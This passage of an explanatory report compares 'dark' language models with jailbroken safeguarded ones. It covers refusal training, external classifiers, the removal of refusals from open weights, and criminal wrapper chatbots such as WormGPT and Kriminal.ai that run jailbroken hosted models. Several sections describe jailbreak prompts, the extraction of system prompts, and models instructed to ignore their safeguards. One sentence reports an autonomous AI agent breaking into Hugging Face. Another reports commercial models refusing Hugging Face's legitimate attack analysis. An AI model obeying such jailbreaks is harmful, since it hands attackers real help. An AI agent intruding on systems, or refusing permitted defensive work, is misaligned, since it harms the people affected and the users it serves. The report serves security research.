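# "Dark" language models and jailbroken ones: how models without safety controls differ as a risk from safeguarded models that are tricked

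## What the two kinds of model are and where safety controls sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots on these models and work to stop them from helping with crime or weapons. A person who wants that help anyway has two main options. One is a "dark LLM", an informal name for a language model that someone has built, altered or sold to work without safety controls. The other is a jailbreak, an input that gets a safeguarded model to answer a request it should refuse. Both can produce the same harmful text, but they exploit different weaknesses, so a defence against one may not work against the other. The difference depends on where a model's dangerous knowledge is stored and where the controls on it sit.

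### Knowledge first, refusal afterwards

Developers train a model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. In this stage the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of words and word fragments, much of it from the web. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions or to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that removing it later is hard. That knowledge can include dangerous material that nobody added on purpose. Developers filter their data, but according to *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025), models can still absorb information about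 subjects such as bomb-making, money laundering and hacking.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a society of magicians has persuaded a developer that its chatbot should never explain how a magician saws an assistant in half. Library books and hobbyists' forums explain the trick, so the base model has very likely learned it. Given the opening lines of a chapter on the illusion, it would probably write a passable next page.

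Safety training comes afterwards. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people rate its outputs, and adjust its weights to favour the answers the raters preferred. The preferred answer to a forbidden request has traditionally been a refusal, so the model now declines to answer a user who asks about the sawing trick.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models' internal states before and after this later training, which helps show whether a model has lost an explanation or only stopped giving it. They took pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France." They ran both through a model, then copied its internal state from the true statement into the false one, one position at a time. The positions where copying pushed the model's verdict from false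 towards true show where the model draws on the stored fact. For one version of Meta's Llama, the maps of these positions from before and after training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Internal states copied from the base model into the finished one nearly always still had this effect.

The same researchers found that refusal behaved differently. They isolated the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. The finished model's pattern worked when they transplanted it into the base model, but the base model's own version had little effect in the finished one. So later training largely builds the refusal and leaves the facts where they were. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a compatible result from another kind of measurement. The internal representations of an instruction-trained model stayed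 very close to those of its base model, with an average similarity of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for answers. The question representations changed more, which suggests that the training mostly altered how the model processes a request.

These are facts about cities and number sizes, and Du and colleagues used models of at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Neither study looked for hazardous facts, such as how to make a weapon. Still, I know of no reason in the results to expect hazardous facts to behave differently, and people can easily restore forbidden answers by removing refusals, which also suggests that they don't.

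According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), refusal training classifies each request as safe or unsafe and teaches a model when to refuse, with less attention to what makes an answer harmful. This works against openly malicious requests but can fail when the user hides a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking request. The paper's alternative is to train the model on the safety of its output. A model trained this way could tell the history of the sawing illusion at length without explaining how the trick works.

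### Controls outside the model

Both kinds of safety training build safeguards into the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes these built-in safeguards from external ones, which work while people are using the model. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, makes much the same distinction between "alignment" and "guardrails".

Anthropic described a typical set of external controls when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. Requests that touch on cyberattacks or on most of biology and chemistry go to an older, less capable model. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A provider that finds such a pattern can close the account. In the magicians' case, a classifier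 might block the explanation even if the model's own training had failed to, and the provider might see from the log that a customer was on a fortieth attempt.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow its general release, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A provider can therefore offer the same weights as a more or less restricted product by changing the safeguards around them.

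External controls also block honest users. Anthropic said at the June launch that its classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines, so the evidence also stayed in-house.

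### Why a downloaded model leaves these controls behind

Users can reach hosted models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, only through the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect, block or record every request. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Safety training comes with the download because it is in the weights, but the provider's logs and its power to close an account do not. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the person running the model can leave it switched off.

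*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A platform can delete its own copy of a model, which deters casual users but not a determined person who has saved the file.

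Some cases fall in between. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) while it stays on the provider's servers. A company can also run an open-weight model as a service and add its own filters, which apply only to that company's users. Theft would turn a hosted model into something like an open one, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

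### Uplift, and four questions to ask of any case

An unrestricted answer may not be useful. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a model than with the means they already have. Explaining the sawing trick provides little uplift, because a library book explains it. A model that pieced together a secret from hundreds of scattered forum posts would provide more.

Uplift also depends on who is asking. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related measure for decisions about releasing weights, called marginal risk, which is the risk a release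 adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Its drawback is that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

Cases can be compared by how capable the model is at the task, how reliably it complies, whether anyone can see the misuse, and whether anyone can withdraw access. The first two factors largely determine how much uplift a user gets, and the last two determine what a defender can do about it.

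### Four routes to an unrestricted answer

The simplest route is a model that was never trained to refuse. This may be a base model, or one that its makers trained to follow instructions without any examples of refusal. It answers a question about the sawing trick as well as its knowledge allows. If it runs on the user's own computer, no provider can see the question or take the model away. But capable models of this kind are hard to get. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a criminal group is unlikely to build one from scratch. A raw base model is also awkward to use, because it continues text and may answer a question with more questions.

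It is far cheaper to start from a good open-weight model and remove its refusals by fine-tuning or otherwise changing the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and they count thousands of open text models fine-tuned for this purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safeguards in July 2026. People call these, and models that never learned to refuse, "uncensored". Once one hobbyist has altered a model, everyone who downloads it can ask about the sawing trick in plain words and expect an answer. These models are as hard to monitor and withdraw as those on the first route, but they are much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed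 ones. The user's hardware may be the tighter limit, since larger models generally give better results but need more computing power, as Cisco Talos points out.

Jailbreaking a hosted model gives a user access to the strongest systems without needing hardware to run them. The user disguises a forbidden request to get it past both the safety training and the classifiers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses the next customer who makes the same request plainly. It may also refuse the disguised request, and the provider may have a record of the whole conversation, close the account and block the method. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden requests to a model, are the most valuable to an attacker. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them completely, and says it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone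 uses them at scale.

The last route is to pay for a wrapper, a service that resells another company's or developer's model under its own name. A customer of an imaginary "MagicianGPT" gets the secret of the sawing trick without knowing which model produced it, yet the answers to all four questions depend heavily on that model. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) described Kriminal.ai, a chatbot for criminals with plans from free to $99 a month. Its sellers denied that it was a jailbreak of someone else's model, but researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that its code named Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the main engine. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok 4 when they asked.

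Other wrappers use open-weight models. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that analysts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one such service. They found that it ran an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to play an AI without restrictions, and that it mostly retold public articles on cybersecurity. Its selling point was that it complied with requests, and it must have been only slightly more useful than a search engine. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* concludes that by the end of 2025 the criminal market had settled on resold jailbreaks of commercial models, with few independent models.

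### What people mean by "dark LLM"

Writers apply the term to different sets of these routes. Fire and colleagues, whose paper helped to spread it, include both models designed without guardrails and models modified through jailbreaks. The security company Group-IB uses it more narrowly, for proprietary criminal models, which it contrasts with the misuse of ordinary chatbots. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* describes one of Group-IB's examples, Nytheon AI, as a blend of open models including DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* uses "dark LLMs" and "jailbroken" chatbots as names for the same group.

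The broad usage obscures how long each change lasts. A jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone uses it and has to work again in the next one, while altered weights stay altered in every copy. Sellers of the wrapper Kriminal.ai market it as a dark LLM, but it runs on a jailbroken hosted model. If xAI identifies the accounts behind it and closes them, the service loses its main model until its operators find another. No company can cut off access in this way to an uncensored model on somebody's laptop.

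## WormGPT and the chatbots sold to criminals, 2023 to 2026

WormGPT was the first dark LLM to become widely known. Simonovich (2025) traced its history for the security company Cato Networks in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*. A developer using the name "Last" started work on it in February 2023, announced it on a hacking forum in March and put it on sale there in June, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost around €5,000.

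WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. GPT-J is a base model, so "Last" had no refusals to remove. But it has only six billion parameters (another name for weights), while OpenAI's GPT-3, released a year earlier, has 175 billion. Customers paid for a model that would answer anything but was much less capable than the free version of ChatGPT.

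On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs named the seller known as "Last" as Rafael Morais, and WormGPT closed the same day. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that WormGPT's makers blamed the media attention for the closure. No company could have shut the service down by withdrawing GPT-J.

It is hard to establish how well WormGPT worked. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a systematic study of the early market, reports that the researchers paid for it and never received access. Other buyers made the same complaint on the forums. The researchers found two cryptocurrency addresses that had taken 84 payments for WormGPT, worth $28,325 in all, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. With so few payments, these addresses can't have served many customers. The last payment arrived five weeks after the service had closed. The seller may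 have kept charging without providing anything, or the researchers may have found an impostor's shop. The price they recorded, €109 a month, is higher than any monthly price Simonovich gives, which would fit an impostor.

### FraudGPT and the later WormGPTs

FraudGPT followed in July 2023. Its seller promised malicious code, hacking tutorials and phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Lin and colleagues paid for it and again received nothing. The seller of a third product, DarkBERT, became alarmed when they asked how well it performed, and refused to deal with them. So they never tested the products that drew the most press coverage. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a November 2023 review of crime forums, reported that many of the intended customers were also sceptical.

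Later chatbots used the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Simonovich gained access to two of them, one from October 2024, whose Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, and one from February 2025. Both wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting Windows passwords when he asked. He then got them to reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that a service adds to every conversation. The 2025 chatbot was Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The 2024 chatbot's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", an open-weight model from Mistral. That chatbot also gave details of its architecture that match Mixtral's.

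A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of which model it runs on, because language models often misidentify themselves. The system prompt is better evidence, because a seller who wants to pass off Mixtral as a new model has no obvious reason to name it in hidden text. Simonovich has high confidence in the Mixtral finding. In the Grok case, the seller rewrote the system prompt within days to try to prevent leaks, which suggests that the first leak was real.

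Neither seller had built a model. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* reports that Cato also found a long system prompt of this kind in Nytheon AI, the blend of open models. Unit 42 nevertheless describes WormGPT 4, another successor, as part of an evolution from simple jailbroken models to specialised commercial tools. The two views are compatible if the packaging has changed more than the underlying models.

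### What 212 malicious chatbots ran on

Lin and colleagues did the most to find out what lay behind these products in 2023. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, searched them with 145 keywords, used GPT-4 to filter the results and checked the remainder by hand. This left 25 advertisements for 14 services. They obtained nine of the services, buying seven and getting two as free samples.

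The study's total of 212 consists of 14 commercial products and 198 public projects from Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can set up a chatbot by choosing a model and writing instructions for it. Many of the 198 were probably the work of hobbyists. The researchers searched both sites for suspicious chatbots and sent each one a set of malicious requests, three times each. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable.

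For most of these, the source code, the network traffic or the chatbot's web page revealed the underlying model. Three of the commercial services hid it, so the researchers collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained a classifier to tell which model had written an answer. It scored 0.87 for both precision and recall on answers not used in its training. Its results for the three services also agreed with the clues the researchers already had, such as a model name in one service's traffic.

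The researchers found only eight models behind the chatbots they could trace. Of the 198 public projects, 196 ran on hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and 174 of those used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Two of the nine commercial services they obtained consisted of jailbreak prompts. Of the other seven, three ran on GPT-3.5 and three on Davinci models, an older OpenAI family. Only the seventh, FreedomGPT, used weights that anyone could download, an altered version of Meta's Llama 2.

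Lin and colleagues instead count the Davinci models as "uncensored", because these models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. That puts four of the seven services in the uncensored group. But users could reach the Davinci models only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI controlled the weights behind six of the seven services and could have cut them off.

The table gives the researchers' results for malicious code. Both percentages are shares of all the answers to requests for code.

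| Service | Underlying model | Answered with code | Code compiled | Working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (hosted) | 78% | 67% | No |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (hosted) | 100% | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 (hosted) | 100% | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 (hosted) | 89% | 52% | No |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 (hosted) | 35% | 22% | No |
| FreedomGPT | Altered Llama 2 (downloadable) | 90% | 21% | Yes |
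| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 (hosted) | 14% | 5% | Yes |

FreedomGPT hardly ever failed to produce code, but only about a fifth of its answers compiled, meaning a computer could turn them into a program. EscapeGPT, a jailbreak of the stronger GPT-3.5, answered less often but produced valid syntax three times as often. XXXGPT also used GPT-3.5 but produced almost nothing with it, so the quality of the jailbreak mattered a great deal too. BadGPT cost $120 a month and Evil-GPT $10, but price was no guide to performance.

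### How useful the output was

Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software, then tested the results on a vulnerable copy. Of the 50 programs, 22 compiled, but none of those worked. Eight only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched the web page that describes it. The services did better on a training website with deliberately simple flaws, where seven of 39 programs contained a successful attack, though a beginner could have found attacks of that kind in a textbook.

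The chatbots did no better at phishing. The researchers showed 83 people a mix of genuine emails, phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5, and phishing emails written by the chatbots. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older phishing emails. The figures for websites were 73% and 58%. The chatbots' emails relied heavily on urgent demands for account details, which made people suspicious. Participants saw no sender addresses or web addresses, so they could judge only the wording and design.

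This evidence suggests that the commercial dark LLMs of 2023 gave their users very little uplift. They cost $5 to $199 a month, while one piece of ready-made malware on the same forums cost $399. Lin and colleagues also compared the chatbots' output with 71 phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages from real attacks and found no match. The comparison could only have caught text very close to what the researchers' own requests had produced, so it is weak evidence that nobody was using the services.

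We can infer little from this about the quality of similar services today, because the models of 2023 were far weaker than current ones. An operator who replaced GPT-3.5 with a current model would have a much more dangerous product without learning anything new about AI.

### The market in 2026

In August 2026 Sophos found an advertisement for a service called Luciferus. Its seller offers it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and says it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify this. Sophos researchers think, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave Luciferus one malicious task, to write a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and it returned source code with an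 explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so the test supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers such requests but does not show whether the answers work.

The seller of MessiahGPT claims to have trained a model from scratch on material that includes dark web archives, with no safety training. If true, this would be a rare commercial example of a capable model that never learned to refuse. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* says that outsiders cannot check the technical claims. The price is one reason to doubt them, since access starts at $8 a month and the seller would need a very large number of customers to pay for training a competitive model. The advertisement also compares MessiahGPT with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024. A seller who thought the product could compete with 2026 models would probably have compared it with those.

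The services that researchers have seen from the inside were more ordinary than their advertising suggested. Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one, which showed a Mistral model playing an AI without restrictions. According to Kommersant, the seller had promised viruses that keep changing their form and automatic scanning for weaknesses in networks, but neither function existed. Of the more than 4,000 people who had registered, only about 200 had paid.

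The same researchers found general-purpose models on sale as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts an ordinary subscription at $20 to $50 a month. Experts quoted in the business newspaper Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) conclude that buyers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models. That is fair for the leaked service, but less so where the seller has a working jailbreak, because the customer is then paying to avoid refusals and may succeed.

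Kriminal.ai, the wrapper that runs mainly on Grok, seems to be a service of this second kind. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports no model or infrastructure of the seller's own, only a shopfront, a cryptocurrency checkout and a jailbreak prompt on top of rented AI. The service's code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but as Todd notes, the code doesn't show how the operators got access, and the chatbot did not confirm that it uses Claude. For specialist tasks, the service lists two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, which it reaches through OpenRouter, a legitimate company that passes requests on to many models.

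### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what is known about these services comes from security companies, which sell protection against them, and from the sellers' advertisements. Both have an interest in making the products sound formidable. Trellix, for example, introduces MessiahGPT as "purpose-built criminal AI" and states that it is not a jailbreak of an existing model, then adds that the claims behind this are unverifiable. MessiahGPT may be more than a wrapper around an existing model, but the advertisement is not evidence of that.

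The wrapper findings deserve more trust because they contradict what the sellers say and make the threat look less exotic, and the best of them are based on source code. An academic group with nothing to sell found the same pattern in 2023. ReliaQuest, which reviewed criminals' forum discussions, also concludes that most criminals would rather misuse existing models than build their own, because it is cheaper, faster and more reliable.

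This evidence is subject to selection bias, though, because wrappers tend to be exposed by a leaked system prompt or a model name left in the code, while a competent group with its own model might leave no such trace and might never advertise. It is also unclear whether some services are wrappers. According to Red Sky Alliance, for example, Trellix could not tell whether a product now on sale as DarkGPT is an altered local model or a wrapper. The evidence that many of these services are wrappers is therefore quite strong, but the evidence that nearly all of them are is weaker.

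The figures on use are the weakest part of the evidence. Kriminal.ai's dashboard shows more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but its operators could display any numbers they chose. Even if the figures are accurate, they average about eight messages per user, which suggests curiosity more than regular use. According to Help Net Security, the security company Resecurity identified a service called DIG AI in September 2025 and reported a notable increase in criminals' use of it over the following months. Rapid7 maintains that the demand is real, but describes many services in this market as short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands.

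Free chatbots may have mattered more than paid ones. Lin and colleagues counted an average of about 10,600 uses for each malicious project on FlowGPT, against about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones, though they could not see what people used them for. The evidence that serious criminals use AI of some kind is better. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found AI chats on exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups, alongside stolen passwords and 46 builds of file-encrypting software. These records are more useful than advertisements because they come from people who were carrying out attacks.

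### Who can switch a service off

A provider can unintentionally disable a wrapper around its hosted model by retiring the model. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired its Davinci models as part of a routine removal of old products. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which their sellers advertised as free from censorship, depended on those models and stopped working.

The provider, however, has to notice the misuse and then act on it. Lin and colleagues reported the 198 public projects in their study to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. XXXGPT ran a public demonstration on Poe for at least eight months, in breach of the site's rules. One of the WormGPTs that Cato exposed in June 2025 ran on Grok, and so did Kriminal.ai 14 months later. Closing one seller's account does little to stop the next seller from opening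 another, and the trade in stolen and resold accounts makes it harder to tell who is sending a request.

A service that runs on downloaded weights doesn't depend on a provider in this way, which is why Sophos considers Luciferus a more stable option than a jailbreak. In Lin and colleagues' sample, FreedomGPT was still running after the Davinci services had gone. An operator who runs an open model on rented servers can still lose access to them, as Kriminal.ai could lose its access to Llama through OpenRouter. But the operator can keep the service going by moving the same weights to another host, which isn't possible with Grok.

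A seller who switches from a jailbroken hosted model to a downloaded one gets a product that no AI company can disable. The downloaded model is less capable, but the gap is shrinking. Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, so the seller gives up about a year of progress at most.

Even then, a service depends on its seller, and WormGPT closed because of what happened to its seller. APEX AI, which Trellix found on another forum, would remove that weakness too. Its seller offers it as software that each buyer runs alone, and if it really is self-contained, copies already sold would keep working after the seller disappeared. The seller also says that it can plan an attack on a company from only the company's web address, but Trellix could not verify that it does this reliably. What appears to be APEX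 AI's successor, however, is a website that charges $100 a month, so its operators can again cut off customers and the police can look for the operators.

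## Open models with their refusals removed: two counts of Hugging Face

Much of what sellers of criminal chatbots charge for is available free on Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of uncensored models. Removing a model's refusals used to take some expertise, but a free tool has automated the work since November 2025. Many uncensored models carry no clear label, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs. Two groups have published large counts with similar totals, 11,598 and 12,360, but the groups counted different things.

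### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

The earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), has the same lead author as the *Malla* study of criminal chatbots. It points out that sending every model harmful requests to see whether it refuses is impractical. Hugging Face held about 700,000 models in June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take more than 13 years. The makers' descriptions are quicker to check but often incomplete. One model's page, for example, gave no information about safeguards but listed a training dataset full of harmful examples.

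The researchers automated this kind of inference. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, along with 1,309 datasets connected to them. They then built a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset and each link records that one came from another. A link might show that somebody trained a model on a dataset, compressed an existing model or merged two models. The method relies on these links because a model probably doesn't refuse if its parent doesn't and its training data contains no refusals.

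To train the system, the researchers used 1,218 models whose descriptions marked them as uncensored and 1,218 whose makers described safety training. They also labelled 89 uncensored datasets and 82 safeguarded ones. A neural network converted the information about each point into a list of numbers, then added that list to those of the point's neighbours in a weighted sum. It learned from the labelled examples how much weight to give each neighbour and which combinations indicated an uncensored model. The network classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

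The system scored about 98.9% for both precision and recall on labelled models kept out of its training, compared with 83% and 74% for a simple keyword search. But the labels came from the makers' descriptions, so these scores mainly show that the system could recover what makers had already disclosed. They are weaker evidence about models with little or no description, which the graph was built to handle.

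Lin and colleagues therefore also ran 106 of the models, 84 they had identified as uncensored and 22 they had identified as safeguarded. They sent each one 55 harmful requests on 11 subjects, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, and the safeguarded ones 23%. For malware, the figures were 89% and 30%. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged 4.24 and the safeguarded ones 1.94.

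The researchers conclude that all 84 models were uncensored, but on average these models still refused almost a third of the requests. The scoring may explain some of these refusals, because it counted any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a refusal, so a full answer with a warning could have counted as one. The researchers took 12 models from each of four production methods and added the models those were made from, so the sample was not a simple random draw from the 11,598.

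A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. Models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion. Someone with modest hardware can therefore get a model that complies just as often as a larger one, though it will usually contain less knowledge. Earlier research that Sokhansanj reviews found that removing refusals did little damage to a model's general performance.

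### Downloads and uses

The 11,598 models had an average of 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. A few models account for a large share of these downloads, and only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000. Seven of the ten most downloaded were ordinary releases from two developers, Mistral and EleutherAI. They include Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads, and GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT. The seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Their developers released them without moderation, so nobody had to remove refusals from them. Most of the people who downloaded them probably wanted a free general-purpose model.

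Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model, and Sokhansanj notes that someone who runs one on a new cloud machine each day may download it every time. But a single download can also supply a website with thousands of customers.

The makers' descriptions give a better idea of what the models are for. Lin and colleagues counted 5,056 models described as offering general uncensored content, 3,446 offering sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, 807 offering unrestricted coding and 413 offering offensive cybersecurity. Some models fell into several groups. On these figures, makers advertise sexual content far more often than help with hacking.

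The researchers found much the same pattern in websites built on the models. They found 188 sites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation and identified the models behind 65 of them. Fifty-two of those sites used at least one uncensored open model. Of these, 37 offered explicit role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month for membership. It had renamed two free models, apparently to hide where they came from. Its rules ban role-play about child sexual abuse, but some users got around the ban.

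Criminals also discuss these models. In 16,106 listings from three underground forums, the researchers found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to use free models to build a replacement for the paid criminal chatbots. Twelve is a small number, but every reader of a forum can use the same instructions, and anyone who follows them no longer needs a seller.

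### Originals and copies

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) separated the people who remove refusals from the people who copy the results. It searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. This left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets.

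A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely, so it needs less memory, usually with a tolerable loss of quality. Most people have little use for a model that needs a rack of specialised chips, even if the download is free. The most common size in the study, 3 to 8 billion parameters, runs on an ordinary gaming computer or laptop.

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. The copying is much more concentrated: three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest, which describes itself as a team, had made 2,905. It takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work. The second selected models whose names or descriptions mentioned the removal of safeguards. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored, and who claims to belong to the first account's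 team. The copiers used models the producers had made public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinated.

Production rose sharply after the tool automated removal. In the 22 months before it appeared, producers published about 89 new originals a month. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods still produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89, so the tool may not explain all of the rise. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, since 21% of all the originals in the study have no information about how they were made.

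The growth seems to have continued after the count ended. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models under one of the usual labels for models with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It judged 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 ambiguous. Lin and colleagues classed only 14 of 229 GitHub applications as malicious, after two security professionals reviewed the set by hand. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling, and they thought most of the others had benign purposes.

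The gap between 25% and 6% comes partly from different definitions. 10a Labs' malicious group covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot. An AI classifier made the judgements in a single pass, and nobody measured its accuracy. Intent is especially hard to judge in security software, because a company testing its own network and a criminal breaking into someone else's may use the same program. The set included 257 cybersecurity tools but only nine dedicated malware generators. The figure of 411 is safer to treat as a rough estimate of how many projects look suspicious than as a count of criminal tools.

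About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed, so the surge in new models cannot have started it. A more likely cause is Ollama, a popular program that lets a user download and run a model with one command. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models, Dolphin, is used in 30% of the applications, largely because it is in Ollama's library. Developers seem to choose the model that is easiest to install, and a few hundred more models on Hugging Face make little difference to them.

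### Why the totals differ

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which models appeared | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What they counted | Models without effective safeguards, whatever the reason | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, plus related datasets |
| How they sorted them | Graph of links, trained on labelled examples | One pass by GPT-5 |
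| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies within the total | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Direct test of the models | 84 uncensored models | None |

The counts differ most in their definitions: the first includes models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which never had safeguards to remove, while the second is meant to include only deliberately altered models. The second also covers the boom that began in November 2025, after the first count had ended. The totals are therefore similar mostly by coincidence.

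The two studies agree more meaningfully that most of the models they counted are compressed copies, which make up 75% of the first total and 66% of the second. Without them, the first count has 2,951 models and the second has 3,471 originals and 547 merged models. Most of the about 12,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face are therefore the same few thousand in different file formats. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (Hugging Face's model pages) through a keyword search that included "roleplay". Because that study also counted pages, its total also overstates the number of different models.

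The broader definition is more useful for estimating which models a malicious person can get, since that person has no reason to care why a model doesn't refuse. The narrower one is better for judging the effect of people who strip out safeguards, or of a policy aimed at them.

### Why copying defeats takedowns

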